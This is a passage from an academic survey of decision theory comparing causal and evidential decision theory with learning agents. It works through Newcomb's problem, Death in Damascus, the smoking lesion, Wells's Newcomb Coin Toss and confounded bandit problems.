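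The value of 5 also does not measure how often the man will survive. If the book is right 90 per cent of the time about where he goes, he survives one time in ten, however he breaks the tie. Over many rounds he would average 1, with an external regret of 4 per round, because always going to the same city would have averaged 5 against the same predictions. The end of deliberation matches a policy without regret only if Death knows the man's probabilities but not how he will break the tie.

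### When no choice is stable

A man who finds both cities equally good must still go to one of them, and *Dicing with death* notes that something other than deliberation must then break the tie. Causal decision theorists disagree about whether he must find the cities equally good before he may act.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, starts from the maxim that rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions. Regret here means wishing that one had chosen differently, and it can arise from a single choice. Arntzenius argues that EDT violates the maxim, because a one-boxer knows in advance that if it looked inside the boxes, it would wish it had taken both, whatever it saw. But a man who resolves to flee to Aleppo to escape Death can also foresee regret. Arntzenius therefore holds that a rational agent is always at the point where deliberation would end. If the agent's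 beliefs about what it will do are divided at that point, he treats them as a decision to randomise in those proportions.

James Joyce reached almost the same conclusion in 2012 from a rule about evidence. As Armendt explains it, an agent must use all freely available relevant information before it chooses. Each change of mind gives the agent new information until it reaches the tie, so it must keep deliberating until then. It may then pick either act.

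Armendt thinks CDT needs neither requirement, because it evaluates the acts correctly at every moment given the agent's beliefs at the time. If thinking takes time or effort, the agent may rationally stop early. In the table, CDT would recommend Aleppo at step 0 and Damascus at step 1. Someone who recognises this kind of problem can pick an act without doing the calculation.

Armendt uses this view to answer Andy Egan's well-known counterexample to CDT. Mary can shoot her rival, which is worth 10 if she hits and −10 if she misses, or refrain, which is worth 0. Most people who shoot have a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim. Mary thinks she is unlikely to shoot and so probably lacks the lesion, which makes shooting look attractive. Egan concludes that CDT recommends an act she can expect to turn out badly. Armendt replies that CDT recommended shooting only on her earlier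 beliefs. Once she treats her leaning towards shooting as evidence of the lesion, CDT recommends refraining, and once she expects to refrain, it recommends shooting again. This reply removes the inconsistency but will not satisfy anyone who is sure that refraining is the only rational choice. Armendt doubts that intuition because it comes from stopping the deliberation at an arbitrary point.

The idea that deliberation should end in a tie has other critics. *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions* (Plommer, 2015) argues that Arntzenius's solution relies on an incorrect calculation of expected utility in many of these cases, and tentatively prefers Joyce's. Wolfgang Schwarz imagines a case in which Death predicts correctly only 60 per cent of the time, while Death's sister kills anyone who ends up unsure what to do. Committing to either city then gives the man a 40 per cent chance of survival,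 and deliberating to a tie gives him none. Yet whichever city he chose, he would want to change his choice.

### Can deliberation reconcile EDT with CDT?

In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that an EDT agent who deliberates properly will two-box. Eells reasoned that whatever lets the predictor forecast the choice must influence the choice through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent who knows its own beliefs and desires therefore already has all the evidence about the opaque box that its choice could give it, so one-boxing is no longer evidence that the box is full. Philosophers call this self-knowledge a metatickle, after an imaginary tickle in the little finger that the agent feels only when the box is full.

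Huttegger (2023) asks whether deliberation would produce such self-knowledge in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Let D be the probability that the box is full given one-boxing, minus the probability that it is full given two-boxing. In the running example, EDT favours one-boxing when 10D > 5, which means D must be above 1/2.

Skyrms had modelled D as shrinking to zero when the agent becomes certain of either choice. For example, if y is the agent's probability of two-boxing, D might be

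$$3.6\,y(1-y),$$

which is 0.9 for an undecided agent. This agent leans towards one-boxing and becomes more certain of it, which makes D smaller. At y = 1/6, D is exactly 1/2, both acts look equally good, and deliberation stops. Only an agent that starts with y above 5/6 becomes certain that it will two-box. Skyrms concluded that deliberation does not reliably reconcile the two theories.

Huttegger objects that Skyrms's agent stops deliberating while its choice still carries evidence. In Huttegger's model, the agent keeps learning about its own inclinations, so D shrinks over time whichever way the agent leans. If D starts at 0.9 and falls by a tenth of its value at each step, it is below 1/2 after six steps. Until then the agent leans towards one-boxing, but afterwards it shifts towards two-boxing and becomes certain that it will two-box. With Nozick's million, the agent needs to know itself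 much better before it favours two-boxing, because EDT favours two-boxing only when D is below 0.001.

If an agent believes that the predictor knows something about it that introspection cannot reveal, D may stay large and EDT may still recommend one-boxing. Huttegger says that such an agent does not act with integrity, because it believes that its choice depends on something other than its beliefs, its values and its decision rule. That seems too harsh for an agent that randomises. If the predictor foresees the draw, the action remains evidence about what is in the box, however well the agent knows itself.

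The reconciliation also depends on the problem. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, considers a version in which fleeing costs 1, so the man gets 10 or 0 for staying and 9 or −1 for fleeing. Without deliberation, EDT recommends staying, because Death will probably find him in either city and fleeing is an extra expense. A deliberating CDT agent ends up fleeing with a probability of about 0.45 if Death is right 99 per cent of the time. (Khan gives 0.474, which does not fit these payoffs.)

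Khan proves that Huttegger's method gives no definite answer here. Suppose the man has learned enough about himself that his choice carries no further evidence, and he thinks Death will be in Aleppo with probability m. Fleeing is worth 9 − 10m and staying is worth 10m, so he should flee if m is below 0.45 and stay if it is above. The value of m depends on how he came to know himself, which the theory does not specify. This does not matter in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing is better whatever the probability that the box is full.

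### "Why aren't you rich?"

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that among 931 responses to a 2009 survey of philosophers, 31 per cent favoured two-boxing and 21 per cent one-boxing. One-boxers have long asked why two-boxers end up with less money if their choice is rational. In the running example, always one-boxing earns twice as much as always two-boxing.

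Wells explains in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* that the argument begs the question if it assumes that the rational act is the one with the higher expected return. That return is an average conditional on the act, so the assumption is just EDT. Wells finds the argument more convincing as an inference from the fact that one-boxers are richer to the best explanation of that fact, which is that they choose better.

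Causal decision theorists have another explanation for why one-boxers end up richer, which Wells traces to Gibbard and Harper. Suppose an observer fills the opaque box with a million dollars for people with blue eyes and leaves it empty for everyone else. Blue has blue eyes, one-boxes every month and receives 1,000,000 dollars. Green has green eyes, two-boxes and receives 1,000 dollars. Blue is richer but leaves 1,000 dollars behind every month, while Green could not have done better. On this view, one-boxers in Newcomb's problem are also rich because of the opportunities they get rather than what they do with them.

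Causal decision theorists compare each agent with someone who faced the same boxes, as external regret does. By that measure, Blue loses 1,000 dollars a month and Green loses nothing. One-boxers instead compare the rewards the agents actually receive.

A learner could tell the two cases apart by experimenting. If Blue tries two-boxing for a few months, the opaque box stays full and Blue earns 1,001,000 dollars a month. If a one-boxer tries the same against a predictor that reads its current policy, the box is empty. Wells's agents cannot discover this difference, because each believes it is making a one-off decision and forgets it afterwards. Defenders of CDT can accept what the learner finds, since an agent that picks its policy before the prediction does influence the prediction. They deny only that this is a reason to take less money once the box is sealed.

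### Wells's case with equal opportunities

Wells looks for a problem in which the agents have equal opportunities but EDT and CDT still disagree. Letting the agent either look inside the opaque box first or pay a fee not to look is not enough. An EDT agent knows that if it looks, it will take both boxes whatever it sees, so looking is evidence that the box is empty. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, this agent will pay up to 799,000 dollars to avoid looking. But if the fee is small, it still ends up richer than a CDT agent, because the predictor still favours one-boxers.

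In Wells's own case, called Newcomb Coin Toss, a fair coin determines what is in a box. After heads it contains a cheque for 6,000 dollars, and after tails an invoice for 4,000. The agent can take the box for free or, pointlessly, pay 3,000 dollars for it. A predictor who forecast this choice controls a light:

- If the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take it for free, the light is on.
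- If the box contains the invoice and the predictor expects the agent to pay, the light is off.
- Otherwise, the predictor tosses another coin to set the light.

The agent may look at the light before it chooses, or pay a fee of 2,000 dollars to choose without looking. With a perfect predictor, the average results in dollars conditional on each choice, before any fee, are:

| | Paying for the box | Taking it for free |
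|---|---|---|
| Light on | 3,000 | 2,667 |
| Light off | −3,667 | −4,000 |
| Without looking | −2,000 | 1,000 |

An EDT agent that looks at the light will pay for the box whether the light is on or off. If it doesn't look, it prefers to take the box for free. Its preference reverses because the light is off three times in four for those who pay, and on three times in four for those who take the box for free.

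An EDT agent that foresees all this pays the 2,000-dollar fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses 1,000 dollars a month on average. A CDT agent looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway, and gains 1,000. Both had the same chance of a cheque, because the coin landed before the predictor did anything. Wells concludes that here the difference in wealth does reflect the quality of the decisions, and rejects EDT.

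Defenders of EDT can object that the EDT agent loses only because it cannot commit to a plan in advance. If it could, EDT would recommend planning to look and then take the box for free. Wells replies that the CDT agent cannot commit to a plan either, so this cannot explain why only the EDT agent loses money.

Two kinds of learning that agree in the simplest versions of Newcomb's problem also differ in this case. Suppose the predictor foresees a learner's choices. If the learner always looks and keeps a separate average for each choice under each light, it will learn to pay for the box and lose 2,000 dollars a month. A learner that compares complete plans will find that looking and then taking the box for free earns 1,000 dollars. An external-regret learner will also take the box for free, because paying costs it 3,000 dollars whatever the box contains. Learning over policies therefore differs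 from applying EDT at each step. Everitt and colleagues make a related distinction when they extend EDT to sequences of decisions, between treating an agent's next action as evidence and treating its entire policy as evidence. They find only one natural extension of CDT.

### Later rounds and missing rewards

Repetition can give an agent a reason to one-box that it lacks in a single choice. Suppose a CDT agent plays ten rounds against a predictor that expects it to repeat its last action, and values all rounds equally. It one-boxes in each of the first nine rounds because this increases its payoff in the next round, and two-boxes in the tenth. Only the last round has the structure of Nozick's problem, so the one-boxing in earlier rounds is no evidence that one-boxing is rational in a single choice.

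An agent also cannot learn from repetition what the other option would have paid. For example, if the predictor foresees the action, no round pays the 15 that a one-boxer supposedly gave up. That figure comes from the rules of the problem, and CDT and EDT disagree about whether it should count.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, shows that an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem can depend on who calculates the reward. The agent wants the highest score from an overseer, who values the money the agent wins. If the overseer sees the money and scores accordingly, the agent's own decision theory determines what it does. If the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took, the overseer has to estimate the money. With a predictor that is right 90 per cent of the time, an overseer using EDT gives one-boxing a score of 9 and two-boxing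 a score of 6. Even a CDT agent then one-boxes, because its action causes the score. An overseer using CDT scores two-boxing 5 higher than one-boxing, so even an EDT agent two-boxes. Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world, so the result concerns which choice the reward encourages, not how an agent would learn to make it.

### Experiments and the smoking lesion

An agent that experiments may destroy the correlation that defines the problem. In the standard example, the smoking lesion, smoking is harmless but a gene causes both a liking for cigarettes and lung cancer. Everitt and colleagues instead use a parasite that makes people want to pet kittens, because smoking is now known to cause cancer.

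Staying healthy is worth 10 and smoking is worth 5, to match the payoffs in the running example. Everyone with the gene falls ill. Half the population has the gene, including 90 per cent of smokers and 10 per cent of abstainers. If a coin toss decided who smokes, the gene would be equally common in both groups.

| | Average for abstainers | Average for smokers |
|---|---|---|
| People follow their inclinations | 9 | 6 |
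| A coin decides | 5 | 10 |

EDT uses the first row and recommends abstaining. CDT recommends smoking because smoking adds 5 whether or not the agent has the gene, and the second row shows the same difference. A learner that randomises produces data like those in the second row, so it learns to smoke. A single person who repeats the choice will also find that smoking adds 5, because whether they have the gene never changes.

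Considering whole policies makes no difference in the smoking lesion, because no policy can change the gene. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor that reads the policy responds to it even when the policy is to toss a coin. A policy-level learner therefore one-boxes in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion, whereas EDT treats the two problems alike.

According to Eells, an EDT agent that already knows it likes cigarettes should smoke too. If the gene affects the choice only through that liking, smoking gives the agent no further evidence about the gene.

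### Learning from one's own inclination

An inclination can be useful evidence even when the agent does not know its cause. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) builds a bandit problem around this idea. An unobserved confounder is a hidden factor that influences both what people choose and what they get. In the paper's example, a casino has two slot machines, and each gambler's inclination depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. The casino knows this, though the gamblers do not, and sets the chances of winning accordingly. The four combinations of these conditions are equally likely.

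| Situation | Gambler is inclined to play | Chance of winning on machine 1 | Chance of winning on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, no blinking | Machine 1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking | Machine 2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, no blinking | Machine 2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking | Machine 1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win 15 per cent of the time on either machine. Inspectors who assign gamblers to machines at random find a win rate of 30 per cent on both, the legal minimum. Neither set of data gives a reason to prefer one machine, but a gambler who always plays the machine they are not inclined to choose wins 45 per cent of the time.

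Bareinboim and colleagues therefore propose that the agent notice its inclination x before it acts and then choose the action a with the highest value of

$$\mathbb E\big[Y_a \mid X=x\big],$$

where X is the inclination and $Y_a$ is the reward that the agent would get from taking a. They call this the regret decision criterion. To learn these values, the agent sometimes has to act against its inclination and record what happens.

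They tested three versions of Thompson sampling. The ordinary version ignored the inclination, and the second treated it as an observed fact about the situation. The third, causal Thompson sampling, also started with the win rates of gamblers who had followed their inclinations. The simulations covered the casino above and a second one. There, gamblers who followed their inclinations did better on machine 1 (40 per cent against 15), while random assignment slightly favoured machine 2 (37.5 per cent against 35). The best strategy was again to go against the inclination. Average total regret over 1,000 runs of 1,000 rounds each was:

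| Algorithm | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | 150.5 | 83.6 |
| With the inclination as an observation | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Causal Thompson sampling | 0.9 | 4.7 |

In the first casino, ordinary Thompson sampling did no better than guessing, which loses 0.15 per round. Its regret is large only because Bareinboim and colleagues compared it with a policy that uses information about who is drunk and which lights are blinking. Its external regret, measured against the better single machine, is almost zero because both machines pay 0.30 on average, so external regret does not show that the learner is missing anything.

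Most of the improvement came from recording the inclination. Causal Thompson sampling also benefited from starting with additional data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the algorithm had to learn from scratch only what happens when the agent goes against its inclination. The algorithm also favoured whichever machine currently looked better, to speed up learning.

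Once the agent knows its inclination, CDT and EDT agree in this casino, since both compare 15 per cent for following the inclination with 45 per cent for resisting it. Eells similarly expected self-knowledge to remove the conflict between the two theories. It does so here because the casino responds to the inclination. If the casino could foresee the final choice and always made that machine the worse one, resisting would not help, and the agent would be in the same position as the man in Damascus.

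Acting against an inclination is not always possible, either. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) describes a medical case in which rich patients, who are generally healthier, always take a treatment, and poor patients take it only when a doctor prescribes it. Overruling a patient or a doctor is often impossible or unethical, so the paper instead uses data on which patients followed the advice they got.

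### Four problems compared

In the table below, the external-regret learners do what CDT recommends wherever CDT gives a definite answer. The policy-level learners agree with EDT when the environment responds to the policy and with CDT when it does not. The last row is the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, played against a copy running the same program.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | External-regret learner | Policy-level learner |
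|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Two-boxes, unless it thinks it may be the predictor's simulation | One-boxes if its choice is still evidence and the predictor is right more than 75% of the time | Two-boxes if it sees both rewards or the predictor reads its policy | One-boxes if the predictor responds to each policy it tries |
| *Death in Damascus* | Has no stable choice and ends in a tie | Is indifferent between the cities, but prefers a coin toss that Death cannot foresee | Approaches a fair coin if Death knows only its policy and it learns slowly | Tosses a fair coin if Death knows only its policy |
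| Smoking lesion | Smokes | Abstains, unless it already knows its inclination | Smokes, because this pays 5 more in every round | Smokes, because no policy changes the gene |
| Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy | Defects | Cooperates if it expects the copy's choice to match its own more than 75% of the time | Defects if it sees both rewards or the copy draws its action separately | Cooperates if the copy tries the same policy at the same time |
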